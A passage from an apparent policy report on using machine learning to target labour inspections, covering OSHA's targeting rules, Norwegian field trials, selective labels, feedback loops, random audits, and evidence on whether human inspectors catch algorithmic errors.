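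Under a new rule, employers likely to be visited might also become more careful, and those unlikely to be visited might relax. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cut-offs for the lists. Those just above were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years. But among workplaces that inspectors had not been assigned to visit, those just above had no fewer injuries the next year than those just below. Employers' reported rates also did not cluster just below the cut-offs, as they would if many had adjusted their figures to stay off the lists.

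This is weaker evidence than it seems. OSHA didn't tell employers that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year, so employers could hardly have known which side of the cut-off they were on. The result for the primary list is also compatible with a difference of about 12% in either direction, which is larger than the estimated effect of an inspection. If an agency published a stable rule and employers learned how it worked, they could respond in ways that OSHA's data can't show.

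### Inspections in Norwegian home care

A Norwegian trial shows how much the measured effect of a visit can depend on which outcome is measured. In 2019 researchers at Norway's National Institute of Occupational Health worked with the labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, to test inspections in municipal home care, where sick leave is high. They randomly divided the home-care services of 96 municipalities into three groups. One group got an ordinary inspection with three weeks' notice, one got a workshop with inspectors, and one got neither. The inspections covered mental strain, work organisation and heavy physical work.

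Inspections improved compliance, according to Garshol, Emberland and colleagues in *The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority’s regulatory tools on compliance*. When inspectors visited all three groups 24 to 30 months later, the services that had already been inspected complied better than the control group. The workshops had no significant effect. In *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*, Johannessen reports that managers in the inspection group were also more likely than those in the control group to say that they had made improvements or planned to.

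However, when Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2022) surveyed the employees 6 and 12 months after the visits for *Effects of the Labour Inspectorate Authority's regulatory tools on psychosocial and biomechanical*, they found no favourable effect of inspection on mental or physical working conditions. The workshops seemed to give employees somewhat more control over their work, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

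There was no clear effect on health either. Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, found 18% fewer days of sick leave for muscle and joint problems in the inspection group than in the control group. But the margin of error ran from 58% fewer days to 60% more, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. Only 42% of employees answered the first survey, and 65% of those later dropped out. The pandemic also began a few months after the visits, which gave managers less time to make improvements.

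The services may have improved their paperwork without changing the work. Real changes may also have come too late for the employee surveys to detect, since the inspectors measured compliance at least a year after the last survey. Garshol and colleagues point out that inspectors can easily see whether a guardrail is missing, while conflicting demands on a nurse are harder to see and fix. This may be why the evidence for inspections is stronger for injuries than for mental strain.

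An authority therefore has to choose which effect matters before it ranks workplaces by the effect of a visit. The trial would give Arbeidstilsynet a good reason to inspect home care if it chose compliance, but little reason for or against it if it chose sick leave.

### OSHA's rule since the study

In February 2024 the three researchers publicly urged OSHA to use machine learning to choose inspections, while acknowledging concerns about transparency and fairness. A little over a year later, OSHA renewed Site-Specific Targeting without machine learning. The new directive still selects high-rate workplaces by their injury rate in a single year, 2023. It runs until May 2027 unless OSHA replaces it, so some inspectors may arrive more than three years after the injuries that put a workplace on the list. The additional list of workplaces with rising rates uses three years of figures, but it leaves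 out workplaces with high but steady rates.

OSHA could achieve much of the estimated improvement without a causal forest, by ranking workplaces on several years of injuries and taking their size into account. Area offices could explain such a rule, and employers could understand it. OSHA also still requires each office to use software that draws between 5 and 50 workplaces at random from its list, which produces the data researchers would need to measure the effect of inspections again.

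## Why can past inspections mislead a model, and how do predictions fare in the field?

OSHA's lottery is unusual, because most inspection records come from workplaces that somebody had a reason to visit. A model trained on these records learns what inspectors found where they chose to look, and its predictions may be badly wrong for other workplaces.

### Outcomes known only for inspected workplaces

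An inspectorate learns whether a workplace breaks the law only if it sends someone. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. A label is the known outcome of a past case, here whether a workplace had a violation. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

Suppose a city has 1,000 small restaurants. Inspectors visit 100 of them, after tip-offs or because something looked wrong from the street, and find undeclared workers in 60. Of the other 900 restaurants, 90 have undeclared workers, so the true share is 15%. If the records include each restaurant's size and trade but not the reasons for the visits, a model will give every small restaurant a score of about 60%. An authority that trusted the scores and sent inspectors to the other 900 would find undeclared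 workers in one visit out of ten.

The usual test on held-back inspections would not reveal the problem, because those inspections also followed tip-offs. About 60% of them found undeclared workers, so the model would look perfectly calibrated. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process the system is supposed to improve. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring unrecorded reasons for past choices makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading.

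Norwegian inspectors often choose the workplaces themselves, from target groups that, according to Ekle, are often larger than the authority has resources to cover. Their choices can therefore depend heavily on reasons that are not recorded. An authority could reduce this problem with little effort by having inspectors write down why they chose each workplace.

Analysts can correct for selective labels if inspectors chose workplaces using only recorded features and every kind of workplace had some chance of a visit. They can then give more weight to the kinds that inspectors rarely visited. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate a model's performance under such conditions. If the choices also drew on information missing from the data, its method can only narrow performance down to a range, which can be very wide. For example,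 if inspectors visit 50 of 1,000 workplaces and find violations in 30, and we assume nothing about the other 950, the true share of violators could be anything from 3% to 98%.

The condition that every kind of workplace had some chance of a visit often fails too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that cases people find very easy to dismiss never enter the data. If no inspector ever visits accountants' offices, the model can only estimate their risk from data on other businesses. The paper suggests that the model can learn from experts' choices where those choices are consistent and there is reason to think they are right. This might be reasonable for accountants' offices, but it would be a mistake for a trade that every inspector skips out of habit.

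*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between decision-makers. Some judges release many more defendants than others, so more outcomes are known for their cases. In inspection, an analyst could take an office that visits 20% of its workplaces, use the model to select the quarter of those visited that look most suspicious, and compare their hit rate with that of an office that visits only 5%. The comparison is fair only if the two offices cover similar workplaces.

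### Two sectors with the same violation rate

Selective labels do more damage when this year's results decide next year's visits. Suppose that 30% of restaurants and 30% of cleaning firms break the law, and that the two sectors are the same size. For historical reasons, inspectors made 800 visits to restaurants last year and only 200 to cleaning firms. The authority divides its 1,000 visits each year in proportion to the violations found the year before:

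1. Last year's visits found 240 violators among restaurants and 60 among cleaning firms.
2. Restaurants produced 80% of the violators, so they get 800 of this year's 1,000 visits.
3. Inspectors again find about 240 violators among restaurants and 60 among cleaning firms.
4. The authority sees that its plan matched the results and repeats it.

The records only reproduce the original split each year, although they seem to confirm that restaurants are the bigger problem. If the authority sent all its inspectors to the sector where it had found the most violators, cleaning firms would get no visits from this year on. Inspectors still find about 300 violators under either plan, but cleaners are harmed because their employers are much less likely to be caught.

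In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved how feedback loops behave in a simple model of one police officer and two districts. The model is an urn with balls of two colours, one colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

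When the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution set only by the starting number of balls of each colour. With 240 balls for the first district and 60 for the second, the first district's share of visits would almost certainly settle between 75% and 85%, and more data would never bring it to 50%.

When the rates differ, the model eventually sends the officer only to the district with more crime, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. But this can take a very long time. If both districts start with 100 balls and the urn keeps every ball, the district with more crime would receive 90% of the visits only after hundreds of billions of discoveries in the quieter one. An authority that looks only at last year's finds would reach that share in about 23 years, since the ratio between the two districts grows by a tenth each year. An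 authority that always visits whatever is at the top of the list could reach it at once.

Sending all visits to the sector with a violation rate of 11% makes sense if the authority only wants to find as many violators as possible this year. But without visits to the other sector, it can't tell if the rate there rises to 20%.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with data from Oakland, California, using past police records for the starting counts and estimates of drug use for the true rates. They gradually removed old balls to represent a system with limited memory. In one simulation, they paired the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on the estimated rates, the top district should have received 57% of the visits, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them. The simulation shows how a similar loop could arise in an inspectorate that uses its records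 in the same way, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

### Counts, rates and complaints

The loop is strongest when a system learns from the number of violations found. Models like those in the Norwegian prediction experiment learn instead from the share of visits in which inspectors find a violation. In the example, inspectors found violators in 240 of 800 restaurant visits and 60 of 200 cleaning visits. Both shares are 30%, so a model that learned from them would rank the two sectors equally.

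Learning from rates weakens the loop but doesn't always remove it. If inspectors make only five visits to a sector where 30% of firms break the law, they have a 17% chance of finding no violations. An authority that then stops visiting the sector will never correct the error. Rates also mislead if inspectors go to restaurants at random but visit cleaning firms only after tip-offs.

Past inspection results can also be used as features in the model. One warning sign in the Greek pilot was a fine in the previous two years. A firm that no inspector has visited has no fines from inspections, so it looks safer than an equally bad firm that was fined after a visit last year.

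Ensign and colleagues propose giving each find less weight the more often inspectors visit the place where they made it. In the example, restaurants received 80% of visits and cleaning firms 20%, so the authority would divide the 240 finds in restaurants by 0.8 and the 60 in cleaning firms by 0.2. Both come to 300, so the two sectors get equal numbers of visits. In the Oakland simulations, a version of this correction brought the urn to the right split. It also improved PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, although its predictions remained noisy. The correction changes only the data going into the program, so an authority could use it even with software it can't inspect.

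Outside reports can also weaken the feedback loop, because people make them whether or not the authority was planning a visit. Suppose the violation rate is 10% in one sector and 20% in another, and the authority wants to divide its visits in that proportion, so that the first sector gets a third. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, that sector ends up with no visits if the system learns only from what inspectors find, and with 27% if outside reports count as much as inspectors' findings.

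The formula assumes that people report violations at the true rate, which is unlikely in labour inspection because fear keeps many workers from complaining. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a similar problem in environmental enforcement. It cites a national Chinese dataset in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of complaints, and the number of complaints varied with income and internet access. It also cites a policing simulation in which unequal reporting shifted predicted hotspots towards areas where people reported more. An inspectorate that relied on complaints to correct its model could therefore replace one bias with another.

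### Missing firms, missed violations and old data

A model can't rank a business that isn't in its data, such as a crew working for cash under no company name. Norway's inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, visits some businesses with no registered employees. It explains that the owner is the only worker in some of them, while others may have staff they failed to register. A model that uses the number of employees as a feature would treat a business in the second group as smaller than it is.

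Sometimes the authority's own rules leave workplaces out. *Automated Call for Action* describes an American clean-water initiative whose initial scope excluded facilities in denser areas, where minorities made up a larger share of the population. A model that only ranks the remaining facilities cannot correct for this.

When inspectors miss a violation, the data show the workplace as compliant, which makes the error hard to notice. If inspectors find 90% of unguarded machines but only 30% of unpaid overtime, a model trained on their findings will underestimate how common overtime violations are. More inspections of the same kind will not correct this error, even though they will increase the model's confidence in its predictions.

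Inspection records also go out of date. Arbeidstilsynet reports that the growth of northern-lights tourism and other adventure tourism has brought rogue operators into new markets, and that its inspectors need to be there early. A model trained on earlier years would have few such businesses to learn from. Results are also delayed, since an inspector may close a case months after the visit. If the authority retrains its model once a year and uses only closed cases, the scores can easily be two years behind.

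### Visits chosen by lot

To find out about workplaces that the model ranks low, an authority has to visit a random selection of them.

In the invented country with 100,000 employers, the authority finds 1,500 violators in its 5,000 visits but doesn't know that it misses another 8,500. If it replaced the 250 lowest-ranked visits with visits to 250 employers drawn at random from the 95,000 below the original cut-off, inspectors would find about 22 violators among them, or 9%. Multiplying that share by 95,000 gives an estimate of roughly 8,500 missed cases, with a margin of error from about 5,000 to 12,000.

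In the 250 visits it gave up, the authority would have found at most about 75 violators, so it finds some 50 fewer overall, or 3% to 4% of its total. With 1,000 random visits, the estimate of missed cases narrows to between about 6,800 and 10,200, but the authority finds up to 210 fewer violators, or 14% of its total. It could instead make 250 random visits a year and combine four years of results, which reduces the yearly loss but hides any change during that time.

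The random visits can also show where the model fails. If inspectors find violations at 9% of the low-ranked workplaces overall but at 40% of the nail salons among them, the model probably underestimates the risk at nail salons. But a sample of only 250 visits may include just two or three salons, so an authority that suspects a particular sector should draw extra workplaces from it.

Random visits are of little use for very rare harms. If one employer in 1,000 uses forced labour, 1,000 random visits have a 37% chance of finding no case. They also reach only employers on the list that the authority samples from. To find unregistered firms, it has to sample places instead, such as streets or building sites, and send inspectors to check who is working there.

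Choosing workplaces at random can't correct for violations that inspectors miss, since they may miss the same ones on a random visit. The IRS, the American tax authority, partly addresses this problem by making its random audits more thorough. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe these audits as checking the whole return nearly line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only particular issues. The IRS then adjusts its estimates for what even these audits miss.

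The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, although the number has been falling. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train a model that selects returns for ordinary audits. It does not train the model on those ordinary audits, whose results depend on how the IRS chose them. Few labour inspectorates could make enough random visits to train a model on those alone, but even a small random sample would let them test one.

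Critics object that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong, and the same applies to random inspections.

### Combining the lottery with the ranking

The authority can combine the lottery and the ranking by giving every workplace some chance of a visit, with a higher chance for those that look riskier. It can then weight the results to correct for the unequal chances.

Suppose 1,000 workplaces have high scores and 9,000 have low ones. The authority picks 400 at random from the first group, a chance of 40% each, and 100 from the second, a chance of 1 in 90. Inspectors find 160 violators in the first group and 5 in the second. Each violator found in the first group counts as 2.5 violators and each one in the second as 90, so the estimated total is 400 + 450 = 850 violators, or 8.5% of all workplaces. The method has no systematic error, but the estimate is noisy, because finding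 one more violator in the low-scoring group would have raised it by 90.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, developed a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling. It groups tax returns by predicted underpayment and selects a group at random, giving groups with a higher average prediction a greater chance. It then picks a return at random from that group. One setting controls how strongly the method favours the riskier groups, and another guarantees each group a minimum chance of selection.

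They tested it on past random audits, for which they knew the outcome of every return. From 2006 to 2014, each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, a share close to Norway's inspection rate. The first two years' choices were random, and results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice. The researchers ran each method on 20 different subsets of the data. These are some of the results:

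| How the method chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Audits that found under $200 | Average error in the estimate for all taxpayers | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions, plus a tenth at random | $41.3m | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, cautious setting | $40.5m | 38% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

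Auditing only the taxpayers with the highest predictions found the most tax, but the resulting estimate for all taxpayers was off by 16% on average. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut this error by more than half and reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the average error, but its estimates varied much more between runs.

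If an authority mainly wants its model to keep receiving data on low-ranked workplaces, reserving a tenth of visits seems to use little inspection capacity and is easy to explain. If it has to publish a national figure, it needs an estimate without systematic error and must accept more noise. Averaging several years of results would reduce the noise but not a systematic error.

The same weighting works for online platforms estimating how much of their content breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found a negligible average error in simulations with rare violations. But the platform's language model can label over a million items a day, so noise is a much smaller problem than it would be for an inspectorate making a few hundred visits.

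The tax results may not carry over exactly to labour inspection. They come from a simulation, and a few returns with very large underpayments make good predictions unusually valuable. Henderson and colleagues also suspect that choosing only the returns with the highest predictions did well partly because the returns were a random sample that changed every year, which gave the model some variety to learn from. They warn that this variety may not be enough in a larger population.

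Inspectors would also have to visit the workplaces the program draws. If they swap an office for a building site where they expect more violations, nobody knows what chance either workplace had of being selected, and weights based on those chances are no longer valid. An authority that wants to leave inspectors some freedom could let them choose most visits and forbid swaps only for the randomly drawn ones.

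### A field trial of model-made checklists

Norway's labour inspectorate has tested machine learning during real inspections, though the model chose what inspectors checked rather than which workplaces they visited. *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment*, by Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues, reports on a trial between March and October 2022. Seven volunteer inspectors carried out 69 inspections with checklists made by the model and 171 with the authority's ordinary ones.

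The inspector entered the workplace's industry and municipality on a tablet. The program searched 59,989 past inspections for questions that inspectors had used at similar workplaces and that seemed likely to reveal a violation. It chose from 1,967 possible questions, and the finished lists had 17 on average. Each time the inspector completed a group of questions, the program updated its estimates and sometimes suggested another question, which the inspector could decline.

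Inspectors found 0.35 violations per question with the model's lists and 0.15 with the ordinary ones, according to the overall figures. These figures greatly overstate the benefit, because almost half of the model-based inspections were in hotels and restaurants, where inspectors find the most violations with any checklist. Most of the ordinary ones were in construction, where they find few. The results by industry are more informative:

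| Industry | Inspections with model's lists | Violations per inspection, model's lists | Violations per inspection, ordinary lists | Violations per question, model's lists | Violations per question, ordinary lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 33 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Construction | 17 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Others | 19 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The overall figure of 0.15 for ordinary lists also doesn't fit the other results. The reported average of 3.7 violations per inspection implies that about 18% of the ordinary inspections were in hotels and restaurants, in which case the average per question should be about 0.19.

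Inspectors found 63% more violations per inspection with the model's lists than with the ordinary ones. The difference would have been about 19% if the ordinary inspections had been spread across industries in the same way as the model-based ones. Flogard and colleagues made their own adjustment for violations per question, weighting each industry by its share of past inspections. The adjusted rate was 0.24 for the model's lists and 0.17 for the ordinary ones, an increase of about 40%, part of which comes from the model's lists being shorter.

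In construction, inspectors using the model's lists found hardly any more violations per inspection (2.94 compared with 2.88). The lists had 17.5 questions instead of 22.1, which might save some time. Inspectors marked 31% of the model's questions in construction as not relevant or not checked, compared with 4% in hotels and restaurants. The model may have had too little information about each site, since its data covered the industry and municipality but not whether the crew was pouring foundations or fitting windows. Only two inspectors carried out the construction inspections, so their habits may explain part of the result.

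The program also counts "not relevant" and "not checked" as if the inspector had looked and found no violation. If an inspector runs out of time before checking the scaffolding, the program treats the scaffolding as safe and updates its suggestions accordingly. Selective labels cause the same problem for whole workplaces, when uninspected ones are mistaken for compliant ones.

The trial was not randomised. Inspectors chose the workplaces in both groups and knew which kind of checklist they were using. They may have used the tablet where they expected it to work well, or looked harder because they were trying something new. Flogard and colleagues let them choose to avoid disrupting normal inspections, and found no significant differences between the groups in workplace size or location. The inspectors' prior suspicions about the workplaces may still have differed.

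The numbers are also small. In hotels and restaurants, the difference of 1.5 violations per inspection is only about one and a half times its standard error, if the published margins are standard errors, as they appear to be. That is below the usual cut-off for ruling out chance, although Flogard and colleagues call the increase significant. The difference per question is clearer, at about three times its standard error.

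Still, there are some reasons to take the improvement seriously. It appears both in hotels and restaurants and in the mixed group of other industries. The extra violations don't seem to have been more trivial, since inspectors responded formally to about 70% of violations in hotels and restaurants whichever kind of list they used. Inspectors also said that the program led them to violations they wouldn't normally have thought of. However, they found its lists harder to memorise and spent somewhat more time following up the extra violations.

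### Test results and field results

Before the trial, Flogard and colleagues had tested the model on old inspections. For ordinary checklists, the old data gave 0.18 violations per question, almost the same as the 0.17 in the field. For the model's lists, one test gave 0.32 and another 0.50, compared with 0.24 in the field. The improvement over ordinary lists in the field was therefore half what the first test had predicted and less than a quarter of what the second had.

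Selective labels probably explain part of this. Old records contain answers only to the questions inspectors asked, so an ordinary checklist is easy to test. When the program proposes a different list for the same workplace, many of its questions have no recorded answer. The test that gave 0.32 used only questions with recorded answers, which past inspectors may have asked because they already expected a problem. The test that gave 0.50 filled in missing answers with estimates based on the same old inspections, so an overestimate could both lead the program to choose a question and raise its score for choosing it.

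Flogard and colleagues suggest that how inspectors use checklists in practice may also matter. An inspector on a real visit can skip a question or run out of time. The field figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 69 inspections. Still, both tests correctly predicted that the model's lists would do better than ordinary ones. Tests on old data may therefore be good enough to decide which system to try in the field, but they are a poor basis for promising how many more violations it will find.

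The 84% precision in the Norwegian prediction experiment comes from a test on old inspections. Nobody appears to have compared it with the results of visits that the same model selected.

### The planned national roll-out

After the trial, the authority planned to turn the prototype into a national system that would replace its 369 ordinary checklists. That had not happened by 2025, when inspectors were still using fixed checklists in visits on accidents, muscle pain and cancer-causing chemicals. Arbeidstilsynet (2025) also used questions from fixed checklists to analyse employers' safety management between 2014 and 2024. Some inspectors may use a later version of the prototype alongside the fixed checklists, but the authority's annual report for 2025 describes a different digital tool to save inspectors time, which checks working hours.

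## Do inspectors catch the system's mistakes?

In the Norwegian checklist trial, inspectors could decline any question the program suggested. Inspectors who receive a list of flagged workplaces may also be free to drop some, as local offices were in the Greek pilot. How much this helps depends on which workplaces they drop. Most research on officials and algorithmic advice comes from other occupations, such as child welfare and policing, but one study looked at restaurant inspectors.

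### Three responses to a flag

Some inspectors may accept a flag without checking it, a tendency called *automation bias*. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two errors that result from it. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, such as a note in the file saying that the flagged restaurant has closed. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an inspector ignores a tip-off about a building site because its score is low.

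Other inspectors may reject flags because they distrust the system, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. According to studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, people rely less on a system after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. This could easily happen in labour inspection, where seven out of ten visits may find nothing serious even when the list is good. Inspectors never see the violators that the system failed to flag, so their experience gives them little reason to doubt its low scores.

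An inspector may also follow a flag only when it confirms what they already believe. This is called *selective adherence* when the belief is a stereotype about a group.

The 100 invented workplaces from the start of the report show what each response does. The system flagged 20 of them, 8 correctly, and missed 2 violators. Suppose that half of the flagged workplaces are restaurants and half are offices, with 4 violators in each half, and that one inspector believes offices are harmless:

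| Inspector's response | Visits | Violators visited | Fruitless visits | Violators not visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Ignores the flags and picks 20 workplaces at random | 20 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Visits only the flagged restaurants | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Reviews every flag perfectly | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

An inspector who accepts every flag visits all the false alarms. One who ignores the flags loses the benefit of the ranking, though an experienced inspector would probably do better than random selection. If an inspector visits only the flagged restaurants, 60% of the visits are still fruitless and half of the correct flags are lost, although the number of fruitless visits also halves, which might look like careful review. The records will then contain violations in restaurants and none in offices. This seems to confirm the inspector's belief, and the records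 may end up in the model's training data.

Even a perfect review of the flags leaves two violators without a visit, because it can only remove workplaces from the list. Finding those two requires checking unflagged workplaces, for example through tip-offs or random inspections.

### Experiments with invented cases

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran an early experimental test of automation bias among public decision-makers. They asked participants to judge teachers and gave them a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They found no automation bias. But in a further test, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so this selective adherence may have little to do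 with computers.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested professional judgement instead of ethnic stereotypes. They invited about 400 Dutch police officers to an online experiment, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios. In each scenario, the officer had to help close off the area around a crime by choosing between two locations, one of which a mock AI system recommended. The researchers knew from interviews which location officers would normally prefer. After a cash-machine robbery, for instance, officers expected the robbers to escape by motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

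Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their professional judgement, by 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (margin of error from about 0.1 to 0.6). Giving a reason had no significant effect.

Officers' average trust in the contradictory advice was between 4.7 and 5.0, well above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The link between trust and behaviour was also weak. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the advice by about 28%, so a difference of 0.38 points would raise them by about 10%. If half of the officers would otherwise have followed the advice, 52% would now follow it. Officers may also have preferred the familiar location for reasons that the trust scale doesn't measure, in which case the true effect on their choices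 was larger.

The scenarios had no correct answer either, so the experiment can't show whether officers rejected wrong advice. Closing off a street while a robber escapes is also very different from planning next month's inspections, when there is time to look things up.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports another policing experiment, with retired officers and members of the public, in which combining text and visual explanations increased the officers' trust without improving their decisions. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes the goal as "appropriate reliance", which means neither rejecting advice stubbornly nor accepting it complacently. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before.

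*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports the largest of these experiments, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either discriminatory or designed to be fair. According to the Commission, the professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

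An earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, instead says that participants largely ignored the advice. Both accounts can be true, because people who ignore most advice will follow good and bad advice equally rarely. But participants did not ignore the advice completely, since their decisions showed less gender bias when they had the fair system.

The study looked at recruiters and bank staff, not labour inspectors, and it measured discrimination rather than whether people could spot a wrong prediction. An inspectorate could still have a similar problem. If a model flags too many restaurants run by immigrants, an inspector who already suspects such restaurants is unlikely to take them off the list.

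### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child scored at least 18 for risk of removal from home, the system labelled an investigation "mandatory", though a worker could dismiss the case with a supervisor's approval.

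A software fault then caused the system to miscalculate some of the inputs to the scores, often by recording a zero instead of the correct value. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. The researchers later worked out the scores workers should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers paid attention to the scores. They sent about 45% of all calls for investigation both before and after August 2016, but their rate for calls that deserved the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%.

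They also caught many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated these calls noticeably less often than correctly scored calls only at the top of the scale. When the system wrongly applied the "mandatory" label, they investigated 57% of the calls, compared with 66% of all calls with the label.

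The call workers were therefore better at catching cases the system had missed than at dismissing false alarms. They could catch missed cases because every call went to a person, whatever its score. An inspector who receives only a list of flagged workplaces never sees the ones the system missed, and can only dismiss false alarms, which the call workers did less well.

The fault was also fairly easy to catch, because the call workers had heard the caller and could look up the correct family history in the county's records even when the score was based on wrong data. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with what the same model would have predicted from the right information, so their results show that people can notice wrong inputs. A flaw in the model itself is harder to notice. If a model has learned from tip-off visits that nearly all small restaurants break the rules,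 each restaurant's file may be accurate and the inspector may see no reason to object.

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed past decisions rather than running an experiment. They also note that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. An inspectorate with a new model might likewise get good results for several years because its staff still know how to choose workplaces without it.

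Later evidence also suggests that people can add useful judgement to an algorithm's score. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection and uses language models to analyse notes of workers' discussions. The analysis suggests that workers redirected investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, whatever risk the algorithm had predicted. The paper calls this part of its evidence only suggestive.

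### Studies of inspectors

The study closest to labour inspection, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), evaluated a pilot in Boston's inspections department, which checks restaurants for health violations. It compared inspectors' judgement with two algorithms, one much simpler than the other. Both predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did, but the department's decisions did not improve, because inspectors overrode the recommendations.

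The inspectors may have had good reasons to override the algorithms. An inspector who skips a high-scoring restaurant to visit one that is badly overdue for a check, or one next door to the last visit, will find fewer violations but may still be doing the job well. In an early draft, Glaeser and colleagues write that the overrides did not improve decisions when judged by the department's other objectives. In a later abstract, they say only that inspectors overrode the algorithms "in part in consideration of other organizational objectives", which explains some of the overrides but does not show that they achieved those objectives. In both versions, they say that better predictions alone did not lead to better decisions.

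Overrides may have helped in Allegheny County but not in Boston because each call worker had new information about the family from the caller that the model did not use. An inspector looking at a list of restaurants may have only a general impression of each. Labour inspectors are in a similar position to the restaurant inspectors when they plan visits from a register, but are closer to the call workers when they have a recent complaint or know the contractor. If this explanation is right, overrides based on a specific fact should do better than those based on a general feeling that the score is wrong.

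A field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency shows that replacing people's judgement can also make performance worse. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts lists of cases that either managers or an algorithm had put together. Analysts with the algorithm's lists completed 5 percentage points fewer cases on time. The algorithm distributed work and did not predict violations, so the result is not evidence about risk flags. But managers seem to have known something useful about the cases or the analysts that the algorithm did not use.

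Norwegian data don't yet show whether inspectors catch the system's mistakes. We can't tell from inspectors' approval of their own targets and of the checklists made by the model whether they would notice a mistaken risk flag.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

If people often fail to catch an algorithm's mistakes, a rule that a person must make the final decision may do little good. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can even do harm. His argument has four steps:

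1. People can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong.
2. Laws and official guidance nevertheless treat human oversight as a safeguard that makes government algorithms acceptable.
3. Officials and the public therefore accept flawed algorithms that they would otherwise question.
4. When an algorithm does harm, the blame falls on the staff who used it, and the leaders and companies responsible for it escape.

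Green cites evidence that people trust algorithms both too much and too little. London police using a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, however, often detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended releasing. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

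Green also gives a reason to expect human review to fail. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one.

This reasoning is weaker when staff have information that the algorithm lacks. Green mentions the Allegheny County study as an exception, though he says the vast majority of research supports the opposite conclusion. Boston's results fit his view better.

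Labour inspection also differs from bail because inspectors can find out whether a flag was right. They can visit a flagged restaurant, look in the kitchen and ask for the contracts, whereas a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Inspectors therefore don't need to be good at judging predictions to catch false alarms, most of which lead to a visit and nothing more. Visits don't help with violators that the system missed, or with flags that an authority acts on without a visit.

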